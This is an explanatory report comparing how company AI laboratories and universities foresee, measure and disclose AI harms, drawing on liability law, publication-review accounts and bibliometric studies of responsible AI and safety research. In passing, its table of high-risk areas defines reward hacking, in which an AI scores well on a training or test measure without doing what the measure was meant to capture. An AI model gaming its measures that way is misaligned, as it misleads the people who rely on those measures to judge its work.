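# Do company laboratories or universities better anticipate the harms of AI?

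## How the two settings differ and what anticipating harm means

Companies and universities carry out most research on artificial intelligence (AI). Company researchers build and improve systems that their employers sell or run for the public, while university researchers teach, publish and compete for grants. Work from both has done harm as well as good. For example, CCC's *Addressing Harms* (2024), by a task force of the Computing Community Consortium, an American body of computing researchers, reports that lenders adopted mortgage-approval software knowing how it could raise profits but not how it could widen inequality, and that automated hiring systems reproduced sexist and racist practices. Which setting better anticipates such harms matters for deciding who should fund AI research, who should check it and whose warnings deserve attention.

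In this report, a company laboratory is a research group inside a firm that sells or deploys technology, whether or not the group publishes. Anticipating a harm means identifying a specific harm before it is widespread, for example by predicting that a particular hiring tool will give women lower scores. A remark that AI may harm society is too general to count.

### Foreseeing, measuring, disclosing and acting

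Anticipating harm involves four activities: foreseeing a harm, measuring it, acting on it and disclosing it. Institutions often do some of these without the others. Suppose a firm sells software that turns doctors' dictation into prescriptions. Three months before release, a researcher in the firm's laboratory foresees a harm, predicting in a memo that the software will confuse similar-sounding drug names when the doctor has a strong regional accent. Colleagues measure the problem by playing 2,000 recordings through the system, and they find five dangerous mix-ups, or one in 400. The firm acts on the result by adding a confirmation screen for the thirty riskiest drugs. But it doesn't disclose the problem, so hospitals that still run an older version, and rival firms whose software has the same flaw, don't learn about it until patients fall ill.

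A university group could fail in the opposite way. It might publish a warning about this exact confusion but have no access to the software, not know how often the error occurs and be unable to change the product. Published papers are the easiest evidence to count, but they are a record of disclosure and provide little information about the other three activities. Even the published counts of papers differ.

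Failing to foresee a harm is also different from failing to look for it. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) traces the distinction to the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated" consequences. Later writers mostly switched to "unintended", which is wider because a person can expect a side effect without intending it. Critics of the switch object that the wider term lets people disown results they could easily have predicted. The CCC task force similarly calls many harms "willfully unforeseen", and holds developers and researchers responsible for what they should have foreseen as well as what they did.

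Measuring harm and disclosing it can even work against each other. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that does not know how dangerous its product is but can pay a cost, *k*, to learn the expected harm, *h*. Customers cannot see *h* or whether the firm has tested for it. If the law requires the firm to disclose what it learns, the test is worth E(π(*h*)) − π(E(*h*)) to the firm, where π is profit. This is the firm's average profit once customers know the true harm, minus its profit when they assume the average harm. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers then become suspicious of a silent firm, but only up to a point, because it may never have run the test.

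A hypothetical example shows the size of the gap. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the firm's profit is 100 if customers know it is safe, 20 if they know it is dangerous and 50 if they assume the average. If disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests earns 60 on average and a firm that doesn't earns 50, so the test is worth at most 10. If disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect some silent firms of hiding bad news, so suppose a silent firm earns 45. A firm that tests then earns 100 if it reports a safe result and 45 if it hides a dangerous one, an average of 72.5. That is 27.5 more than it would earn by staying silent without testing, so the test is worth up to 27.5. The firm would therefore run a test that costs 15 only if it could hide a bad result.

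Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. The benefit of voluntary disclosure, however, comes from firms reporting more favorable findings, while they keep unfavorable ones to themselves. The result also depends on who pays for the harm. Under strict liability, where a firm must compensate injured customers even if it was careful, customers no longer need to know the risk, and the two rules have the same effect. The model also covers only harm to customers, whereas AI systems often harm people who never bought them.

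### What pushes company laboratories

Revenue gives a firm a reason to look for harm if its customers can recognise danger and will pay to avoid it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, doubt that buyers of AI can recognise danger, because outsiders can no more judge a complex model than they can judge aviation software. The buyer is also often not the person at risk. If a court system buys biased software for pre-trial risk assessment, the harm falls on the accused. Inside the firm, according to the CCC task force, managers often reward people for "writing code" and other local benefits, so an employee who spends a month searching for harms gets little credit for it.

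Competition may make firms more careful, since a firm can win customers from a careless rival. It may also leave less time for testing. In the scenario Askell and colleagues describe, one firm cuts its safety spending to move faster, and its rivals cut theirs to avoid falling behind. The firms end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. The argument depends on a large advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage may be small, because latecomers can borrow from the leader's research and know more about the market. They also suggest that drug companies do not cut safety spending in this way because regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies themselves.

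Product liability is a seller's legal duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* explains that, in theory, damages raise the cost of selling unsafe products and so encourage firms to make safer ones. A firm that wants to avoid paying damages should look for defects before its customers find them, but the search creates a problem because it produces documents.

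Taylor (1993), in *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis*, traced the problem to a feature of American law. People suing over a defective design generally must prove that the maker knew of the defect to win punitive damages, which punish the maker on top of compensating the victim, but not to win ordinary compensation. Test results can supply that proof, so a firm may prefer not to test. In one case Taylor cites, a court in Illinois held that punitive damages were justified against the seller of a drain cleaner who knew that moisture could make an unopened can explode, and sold it unmodified. In another, a surgeon burned an eye on a poorly insulated optical instrument. The court required "clear knowledge" of a highly probable risk, and observed that nobody had reported an injury of that type to the maker before. Taylor proposed letting firms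 withhold their safety analyses from plaintiffs who seek punitive damages, which would lead to more testing but less disclosure.

The same fear can discourage ordinary written criticism. In *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, Castaing (1994), a car engineer arguing for the industry's side, imagined an engineer who proposes antilock brakes that pulse 20 times a second instead of five. Her memo could lead to better and cheaper brakes, but it could also be used in court as the "smoking gun" that proves the company knew its existing brakes were deficient. An AI researcher who describes a model's faults in an internal message runs the same risk to the extent that liability law covers AI systems, a question plaintiffs are now testing in court.

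Concern for reputation also both encourages and discourages companies from examining harms. A scandal damages a well-regarded firm more than an obscure one, and Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, point out that public work on the ethics and social effects of AI can earn the trust of regulators and customers. But a firm that wants to be trusted also has reason not to welcome embarrassing results about its own product. Companies would therefore probably write more freely about harms in general, or harms they have already repaired, than about current faults in products they sell.

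Companies' clearest advantage is access to usage data, the records of what people do with a system. A professor can guess that people will ask a chatbot for medical advice, but the company can count how many do and read the chatbot's answers. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this access exposes faults that outsiders cannot see, and that some faults, such as toxic language, may become evident only at large scale. But usage data mostly describe users, so they are a poor guide to harms to other people, such as a job applicant whom a system rejected or a stranger whom it slandered. A company with good data may also be tempted to release a system first and watch for trouble afterwards, and whatever it counts becomes the kind of knowledge that Taylor's plaintiffs look for.

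Publication review is a company's internal check on whether, and in what form, its researchers may publish. It can prevent harm by delaying the release of dangerous details, such as a method of attack, until engineers have fixed the weakness, but it can also hold back bad news. Much of the recent testimony concerns Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists, that vetting had become stricter and bureaucracy had increased. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, management delayed some papers by up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. Carlini, in *career update*, recounts from experience that approval became "considerably more difficult"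 over several years, until the work that seemed most important was no longer feasible there. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among the laboratory's London employees over legally binding limits on what they may say. These accounts come from dissatisfied staff at one company, so they establish that such review can suppress unflattering results but not how often it does.

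### What pushes university researchers

University researchers compete for priority, the credit for reporting something first. This makes new harms attractive to report, especially harms in a famous company's product. A second team that measures the same harm more carefully, or checks whether next year's version still has it, gets much less credit. For researchers who invent new techniques, competing for priority mainly discourages caution, because somebody else may publish during a month they spend studying possible misuse.

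Grants can support years of work on harms that no customer would pay to investigate. But applicants seeking money for a new technique have good reason to stress its benefits, and the CCC task force sees little incentive for academics to emphasise harms, since promotion depends on publications and grants. Companies also fund some academic research, and Ahmed and colleagues cite a body of scholarship on whether this funding compromises the independence of research into AI's effects.

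Tenure, a permanent post from which a university cannot easily dismiss its holder, ought to make people bolder, because a tenured professor can publish something that angers a large company and keep the job. Doctoral students and junior staff must first earn this protection with publications. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) names tenure and academic freedom as the conventions that have protected scholars' independence. Academic freedom, the right to choose one's own questions and publish the answers, spares professors the kind of publication review that companies practise, but it also protects those who would rather not think about consequences.

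A study on people usually needs approval before it begins from an institutional review board, a committee, usually at a university, that reviews research on human subjects. Under the American federal rule in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board can demand changes, refuse approval or halt a study that causes unexpected serious harm. At least one member must come from outside the institution, and at least one must have mainly non-scientific concerns. The first approval criterion is that risks to subjects are minimised, and this requirement was still in the Justice Department's version of the rule, eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, in July 2026. The procedure makes researchers write down foreseeable risks in advance, which few other parts of academic life do. It may also make them complacent if they treat approval as a judgement of the whole project,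 because the rule tells boards to disregard the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research.

University researchers are further from users, so they have no sales to protect and less reason to ignore a fault, but they also lack the data to find it. The CCC task force thinks distance from deployment also tempts researchers to concentrate on benefits. Chesterman and Loy think the gap between universities and companies is widening as data, computing power and engineers move to private laboratories, making it harder for universities to reproduce or contest the results of proprietary models. Neither universities nor companies are close to the people affected by a system they did not choose. The task force thinks these people often easily spot harms that developers miss, but projects in both settings do not routinely consult them.

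### Researchers in both settings, and in neither

The contrast is less sharp among individuals than among institutions. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, all of whom had collaborated with industry, interned there or held a full-time job there. Professors take part-time company posts, company researchers return to teaching, and many papers list both company and university affiliations. Crediting a joint paper to only one side would misstate who anticipated which harms.

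Non-profit research institutes, charities and campaigning organisations that test AI systems form a third setting. They neither sell products nor award tenure. They depend on donors rather than customers, and those donors may reward alarming findings or discourage criticism of their own companies.

### Judging foresight after the event

Comparing these settings requires hindsight, which makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Castaing's brake memo, written as a suggestion for improvement, reads as a confession after somebody has crashed. To judge a warning fairly, we need to know what the writer predicted, how confidently, on what evidence and among how many other worries. A memo that lists forty possible problems, one of which comes true, shows less foresight than a memo that names only that one.

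The available documents also bias the comparison. University warnings are usually public from the start, whether or not the harm later occurs. Companies' internal warnings tend to come out through leaks or lawsuits, and lawsuits follow harms that occurred. The company memos that outsiders can read are therefore disproportionately ones that proved right and that managers ignored, which makes company researchers look better at predicting harm, and their employers worse at responding to warnings, than the full record would.

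Warnings that proved false are just as easy to forget. Suppose one laboratory issues 100 warnings, of which five come true, and another issues six, of which four come true. Someone who looks only at the harms that occurred and checks who predicted them will score the first laboratory higher, five to four, although its warnings were nearly useless for deciding what to do.

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on how one defines them. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 health and environmental cases that other writers had described as overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and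 Southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. Hansen and Tickner infer that false alarms are rare.

Their definition suits a study of regulators better than a comparison of laboratories. It excludes the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism because no regulator acted on it, even though the researchers who raised the alarm were wrong. A list of alleged overreactions also cannot give an error rate, which requires a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Allan Mazur came closer to that design. He took 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, some true and some false, and asked which features visible at the outset, such as the source of the alarm and the biases of its sponsors, distinguished the true warnings from the false ones.

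Another difficulty is that a warning looks false when people heed it in time, because the harm never happens. If the confirmation screen in the hypothetical prescription software works, no patient takes the wrong drug, and the worry in the researcher's memo seems needless to anyone who hasn't seen the test results, which showed one dangerous mix-up in every 400 recordings.

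## What companies and universities publish about harm

Bibliometric studies count and classify publications, authors, citations or patents. They cannot show what a laboratory knew but did not disclose, but they cover far more institutions than case studies can. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies give a smaller share of their AI research to its ethical and social effects than universities do. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that leading companies give a larger share of their work on generative AI to safety and reliability than universities do. The two teams counted different kinds of research, by different firms, in mostly different years, so their findings do not necessarily contradict each other.

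### Responsible AI research from 2010 to 2022

Ahmed and colleagues use "responsible AI" for research on the ethical, social and legal effects of AI. They began with 1,771 firms that held at least one American AI patent and gathered the firms' 679,919 peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022. For comparison, they gathered 5,265,419 papers from 100 universities that lead in computer science. Both totals include papers on every subject, so the team still had to pick out those on AI and, among them, those on responsible AI.

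They did this with a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort papers. They trained it on 930 responsible AI papers from the three main conferences in that field and 6,425 papers from general AI conferences and journals. One component's score, based on a paper's abstract, made up 70% of the total, and another's, based on the title and the name of the journal or conference, made up 30%. Papers that scored above 50% counted as responsible AI. The team checked 500 papers by hand and found that the classifier had sorted 92.4% correctly.

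They then repeated the work with more than 170 keywords, chosen with the help of eight experts, and again with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Keywords alone count too many papers, since "fairness" also turns up in papers about sharing a WiFi network. But all three methods produced the same gap between companies and universities, so the gap is unlikely to come from one program's mistakes. The choice of examples is a more serious limit, because it ties the definition of responsible AI to what three conferences publish.

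Ahmed and colleagues mainly compared the 100 firms and the 100 universities that publish most on AI. They plotted each institution's number of responsible AI papers against its number of AI papers and drew a line through each group. The two groups produce similar amounts of ordinary AI research, but the companies' line is flatter, so extra AI research brings fewer extra responsible AI papers at a company than at a university. Weighting papers by citations hardly changed this. Each paper's weight was its citations divided by one plus its age in years, so a four-year-old paper with 50 citations counted as 10. A few firms moved up under this measure, which Ahmed and colleagues suggest may be because firms publish only their best work.

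Companies publish less responsible AI research than universities on average, mostly because many firms publish a good deal about AI and almost nothing about its effects. IBM, Google and Microsoft publish such research at rates comparable to those of elite universities, so one can't infer from the overall gap that a researcher at Google is less likely than a professor to write about AI's social effects. Of the 50 most-cited papers from the responsible AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, half had a company author and six had only company authors. Ten of the 50 had a Google author and nine had a Microsoft author.

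Companies also had a smaller presence at responsible AI conferences than at general ones. From 2018 to 2022, the share of papers with at least one company author stayed between roughly 20% and 23% at the three responsible AI conferences, but rose from 29% to 37% at ten general AI conferences. Ahmed and colleagues also counted firms, and found more than 250 at each general conference but only 33, 28 and six at the responsible AI ones. That comparison is less fair, because small conferences attract fewer firms whatever their subject, and the responsible AI conferences published 851 papers in those years while the general ones published 63,526.

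To compare topics, the team examined 10,408 responsible AI papers written only by university authors and 391 written only by company authors, using programs that group abstracts by shared vocabulary. Company papers focus on bias, algorithmic fairness, human-AI interaction and explainable AI (methods for showing why a system reached a decision). University papers also focus on bias, but they cover moral questions, accountability and effects on society more than company papers do. Both groups write about privacy. Company abstracts mention human rights and environmental damage less often than university abstracts do.

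At general AI conferences, by contrast, companies and universities publish on very similar topics, so the difference is specific to research on AI's effects. The obvious explanation is that there are customers for work on some of these topics. A bank may have to tell people why it refused them a loan, so it will pay for software that can explain the refusal, but not for a paper arguing that it shouldn't use such software.

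Ahmed and colleagues also report that companies tend to publish on certain topics after universities have introduced them. This is the closest the study comes to testing foresight, and it favors universities. But the test is weak because the order of publication shows only who disclosed a concern first. A company may have known of a problem for years without publishing, or may have held a finished paper in publication review.

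### How 11.2% of firms became 34.5%

According to the revised version of the study, dated January 2026, 34.5% of firms that publish AI research have published on responsible AI. Summaries of the first version usually give 11.2%. The two figures appear to come from the same data and differ only in the threshold used. In the first version, of the 519 firms with at least one AI paper, 65.5% published no responsible AI paper in the 13 years covered, 23.3% published one to four, and 11.2% published five or more. The last two groups add up to the revised figure of 34.5%.

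A December 2024 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute probably helped spread the confusion. In it, Ahmed and colleagues described the 11.2% as the firms "involved in responsible AI research", without mentioning the five-paper threshold. They also wrote that about 90% of AI companies do no responsible AI research. That percentage is of all 1,771 firms with an AI patent, most of which published no AI research, which is why it seems to clash with the other two figures.

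| Responsible AI papers, 2010–2022 | Approximate number of firms | Share of the 519 firms that publish AI research | Share of the 1,771 firms with an AI patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 179 | 34.5% | 10.1% |
| Five or more | 58 | 11.2% | 3.3% |

Neither threshold is ideal. A firm can meet the lower one with a single paper in 13 years, which shows little commitment, and a small firm with only six papers on AI could not reasonably produce five on its social effects. The slope of the line through the 100 leading firms is a better measure because it accounts for how much each firm publishes.

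The revision also softened the first version's conclusion that market incentives to improve AI far outweigh incentives to develop it responsibly. It says only that market incentives shape the research of different organisations differently, and it gives more attention to the firms that do well.

### Patents and code

Published research may have no effect on any product, so Ahmed and colleagues checked whether firms use responsible AI research by looking at patents, which list earlier work related to the invention. They searched more than 32 million citations from American patents to scientific papers. The patents cited 88 company papers on responsible AI and 7,532 on other AI topics. They cited 396 university papers on responsible AI and 15,236 on other AI topics. IBM, Microsoft and Google, the firms that publish most on responsible AI, also cite it most in their patents. For example, one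 IBM patent for detecting unintended bias in chatbots cites several responsible AI papers.

Patents cite few responsible AI papers partly because few exist. When plotting their results, Ahmed and colleagues used 2.5% as the projected ratio of responsible AI papers to all AI papers. Of the university AI papers that patents cite, 396, or about 2.5%, are on responsible AI, roughly what one would expect if inventors treated it like any other AI topic. The share for company papers is lower, about 1.2%, but companies also publish proportionally fewer responsible AI papers.

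The team ran a narrower search of 141,770 AI patents and found citations to only three company papers and 17 university papers on responsible AI. But those patents end in 2018, the year the field's best-known conference, FAccT, first met, so they could not cite research published later.

Responsible AI research appears to reach code much faster than it reaches patents. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, by Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, tracked 1,747 responsible AI papers from 2015 to 2022. Only 97 of them (5.6%) had reached a patent, after an average of more than eight years. About half (860) had led to a public code repository, typically within about a year.

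The figure for code is probably too high, though, because Septiandri and colleagues built their collection partly from a website that lists papers with public code. They also dropped papers with few citations. Their counts by institution do support one of Ahmed's findings. Google had 31 papers in the sample, nearly as many as Carnegie Mellon University with 32 and more than Stanford with 21.

Firms can also apply research without patenting anything. Ahmed and colleagues give the examples of IBM's AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness, and Salesforce, whose product teams use a procedure for thinking through the consequences of a design. A toolkit shows that a company has made research usable, but neither patents nor code repositories show whether anybody used the toolkit to repair a product.

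### Safety research on generative AI since 2020

Strauss and colleagues studied research on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) from January 2020 to March 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from a set of 9,439. This category includes alignment (trying to make a model behave as people intend), testing, bias, privacy and security.

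Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of its citations. By this measure, 255 of the companies' 1,527 papers were on safety and reliability, as were 438 of the universities' 3,578. Strauss and colleagues report these shares as 16% and 12%.

The companies' safety papers are mostly about models before release, mainly their alignment and testing. Research on ethics and bias is far more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues worry most about the shortage of deployment-stage research, which examines how systems behave once real users have them. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-risk areas and found that papers in these areas made up 4% of company output and 6% of university output. The table gives their counts,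 adjusted for authorship, and rates calculated from those counts.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
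| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Its row in the table is one of the smallest for both companies and universities, and Strauss and colleagues found no papers in that category on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

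The universities' lead in high-risk areas comes almost entirely from medicine and misinformation. The other high-risk areas account for about 32 of every 1,000 university papers and 35 of every 1,000 company papers. Companies are well ahead on accuracy, probably because customers notice and complain when a chatbot invents facts. Misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer, and companies publish about a third as much on it as universities do, relative to their total output.

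The eight areas are also a loose measure of concern about harm. A paper counts under finance if its abstract contains the word "financial", even if it is about predicting share prices. Strauss and colleagues classed only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers as safety research. The 4% and 6% therefore overstate how much companies and universities publish about harm in these areas, though papers the count misses because they use other words may offset some of this.

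Company papers are cited much more often than university papers. The 1,527 company papers had 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each, while the 3,578 university papers had 78,858, an average of 22. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The data omit an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations and would widen the gap.

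Citations show which papers other researchers build on, but not whether the work was original. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies often develop ideas that universities established. Still, the citation gap gives companies considerable influence over which harms the field studies. A doctoral student who wants to work on alignment can start from a large body of company papers with well-known methods and tests, while one who wants to study how chatbots affect lonely people has much less to start from.

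### Why the two studies disagree

Safety papers make up a larger share of the company papers than of the university papers, with or without the adjustment for authorship. Before adjusting, Strauss and colleagues list 383 company papers on safety and 2,157 on generative AI, compared with 795 and 6,104 for universities. Dividing the safety count by the generative AI count gives 17.8% for companies and 13.0% for universities. The generative AI counts seem to exclude the safety papers, though, since all four numbers add up to 9,439, the study's total. Including the safety papers in the totals gives 15.1% for companies (383 of 2,540) and 11.5% for universities (795 of 6,899).

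The studies' definitions explain much more. Suppose one team trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and another studies whether tenants can appeal when screening software rejects them. Strauss and colleagues would count the chatbot paper as alignment. Ahmed's classifier might well label it ordinary AI research, because it learned to identify responsible AI research from conferences that publish papers like the tenant one. Strauss and colleagues would count the tenant paper only if the software used generative AI. Their testing category also includes measuring how capable a model is, which a company would do even if it had no interest in safety.

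*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) helps show how far the two kinds of research overlap. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the three responsible AI conferences from which Ahmed and colleagues took their examples. Silva deliberately defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Of the 2,182 papers that met this definition, only 63 appeared at the three responsible AI conferences. A classifier trained on papers from those conferences would therefore have had very little safety research in its training data.

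The years covered matter almost as much, because Ahmed's data stop in 2022, just before research on language model safety took off. In Silva's count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook papers on AI ethics. About 93% of the safety papers appeared after 2022. Even with Strauss's wide definition, Ahmed and colleagues would have missed most of the work that puts companies ahead.

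The two teams also chose different firms. Ahmed's main comparison covers the 100 firms that publish most on AI. Strauss and colleagues chose five leading generative AI companies. Two of these, Google and Microsoft, are among the three firms that Ahmed and colleagues found to match elite universities. A comparison of the best company laboratories with the best universities will favor companies more than a comparison across 100 firms.

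The last difference is in what the studies counted as a publication. Ahmed and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed papers. Strauss and colleagues also included preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of peer review, and research posts from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. Without those websites, the study would have included nothing from Anthropic, because the database that supplied most of the papers contained none of its work. Including company posts is reasonable for measuring what a laboratory has disclosed, but it lets the company decide what to call research without outside review.

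The results are compatible because the leading laboratories publish a great deal about making models behave as intended, while companies in general publish little about what AI does to people. Silva found that only 11% of the safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts, which suggests that these subjects are quite different. Fewer than 1% of the safety papers draw on deployed systems. A high count of safety papers is therefore poor evidence of attention to the people a product may harm. Silva does not separate company authors from university authors, however, and abstracts omit much of a paper's content, so these numbers are not enough to determine whether companies or universities pay more attention to people.

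### What the leading laboratories choose to study

A study of three companies supports this reading. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers worked for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation outside both companies and universities. They included only technical work meant to prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, and excluded work on systems already in use.

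Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Ten were about robustness, or how well a system handles unusual inputs, and nine were about testing models for dangerous abilities. Only one was about deliberately building small models that misbehave so that researchers could study them. None dealt specifically with the safety of several AI systems interacting or with ways to limit the damage from a model that its developers do not trust.

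Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern by what a company gains from each topic. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also improves the product by making chatbots more helpful and protects the firm's reputation by making them less likely to offend. They expect companies to remain less interested in misbehaving models, interactions between systems and designs that are safe from the start, and suggest that governments, charities or universities may have to fund this work. They base this forecast on incentives and deliberately leave out the personal convictions of staff and managers, which may lead a laboratory to do more than its commercial interest requires.

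The map also shows how easily an error can distort a small count. An error in the code excluded relevant papers from the first version, and IAPS's summary, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, still gives the uncorrected total of 61. Even the corrected search finds only papers that a company links on its website or that have certain safety terms in the title. Delaney and colleagues add that some safety research stays unpublished for good reasons, for example because it would help attackers. Other work stays unpublished because it would help competitors or because nobody wants to take the trouble to write a paper.

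*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) extends the count for the same three companies to the end of 2025. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and uses a language model to judge from the title alone whether each was about safety. The share of safety work fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The decline at Anthropic is surprising because the company has a reputation for caring more about safety than its rivals.

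This trend deserves little weight. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so one or two posts in a typical year could change it. The author also warns that an entry in a list of papers is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page, and that Anthropic may simply have started to publicise its products more. The share of safety papers can fall even as their number grows, if other publications grow faster.

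These counts leave out what companies do about harm without writing a paper. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies based on interviews with, surveys of or observation of people who build AI in companies. Practitioners in these studies had limited training and uneven support from their organisations, and they lacked methods that suited their daily work. A large firm may therefore publish excellent research on bias while one of its product teams lacks the time or training to use it.

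### Joint papers and company money

All of these comparisons assume that a paper belongs to a company or to a university, but this can be uncertain. Deng and colleagues' own paper has nine authors, of whom five gave Microsoft Research as their affiliation, three gave Carnegie Mellon and one gave the University of California, Los Angeles. Ahmed and colleagues' main rule counts it as a company paper because at least one author works for a company. Their alternative rule averages the company share of each author's affiliations, so the paper counts as five-ninths company. Strauss and colleagues would assign five-ninths to Microsoft and three-ninths to Carnegie Mellon, and would leave the last ninth unassigned because they did not study the Los Angeles university.

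*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses another rule, marking a reference as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. The paper by Deng and colleagues meets this rule by a single author, so it would have lost the label if one of its five authors had moved from Microsoft to a university before publication. Ahmed and colleagues found that changing the rule did not alter their main trends, so the choice of rule matters less for large totals than for judging who deserves credit for a particular warning.

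*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that papers written jointly by companies and universities have grown in both number and share at leading AI conferences since 2017 and 2018. Its lists of the most productive institutions include Microsoft Research Asia, Alibaba and Tencent among companies, and Zhejiang and Tsinghua among universities. Strauss and colleagues studied only American universities and companies based in the United States or owned by American firms, which leaves another gap in the evidence. Joint authorship also complicates the record of impact statements at NeurIPS, one of these conferences.

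Company ties are especially common among influential papers. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008 and 2009 and a decade later. It found that 71% mentioned no societal need, and that the share with corporate ties nearly doubled over the decade to 79%. These findings do not show that company money made authors less interested in society. The 100 papers were also the field's most successful technical work, and a typical paper may have had fewer corporate ties.

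Papers written entirely by university researchers can still have ties to companies, which fund academic research through grants, fellowships and gifts. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for research on smoking. They reported that, of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities, more than half had received support from large technology companies. Their argument does not depend on bribery, because professors who rely on a company for their next grant may avoid a question that would embarrass it. Research avoided for this reason would not appear in any count of papers.

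One reply to this argument is that company funding does not prove bias, since companies may fund professors who were already working on topics that interest them. Company partners can also provide data and computing power that researchers need to study some harms. Ahmed and colleagues accept part of each position. They recommend more collaboration between companies and universities, so that research reaches products, and also want public money for research that is independent of companies. They found that half of the most-cited responsible AI papers have company authors. This suggests that company involvement does not keep research from being influential, though it is weak evidence about which questions the researchers felt free to ask.

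Hidden funding could also distort the comparison of topics. Ahmed and colleagues removed joint papers to compare pure company work with pure university work, but they sorted papers by the authors' employers, not by who paid for the research. If company grants draw professors toward the subjects that companies prefer, some of the 10,408 university papers already reflect company priorities. The difference between what companies want to study and what independent academics would study may then be larger than Ahmed and colleagues measured.

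Funders other than companies also have preferences. Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about human extinction, which they regard as speculative, shaped company research and then spread to university centers at Berkeley and Stanford. Silva describes AI safety as a community with overlapping sources of funding, much of it outside universities. Their own studies would be hard to classify as either company or university research. Silva did the research on a fellowship from Black in AI Safety & Ethics. Strauss and colleagues worked at a non-profit research council, a London university and a technology publisher, with grants from three foundations, one created by the founder of eBay.

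## Impact statements at NeurIPS and what researchers say they do

Most AI researchers never write a paper about harm, so counts of such papers are weak evidence of whether they consider the harm their own work might do. In 2020, the NeurIPS conference required every author to include an impact statement, a passage on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. For one year, company and university researchers answered the same question about their own research.

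### How the rule worked

The organisers gave authors little guidance. The statement did not count toward the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical papers could simply write that the question did not apply. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the organisers were also unclear about the penalties. The organisers promised in one document not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but warned in another that they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

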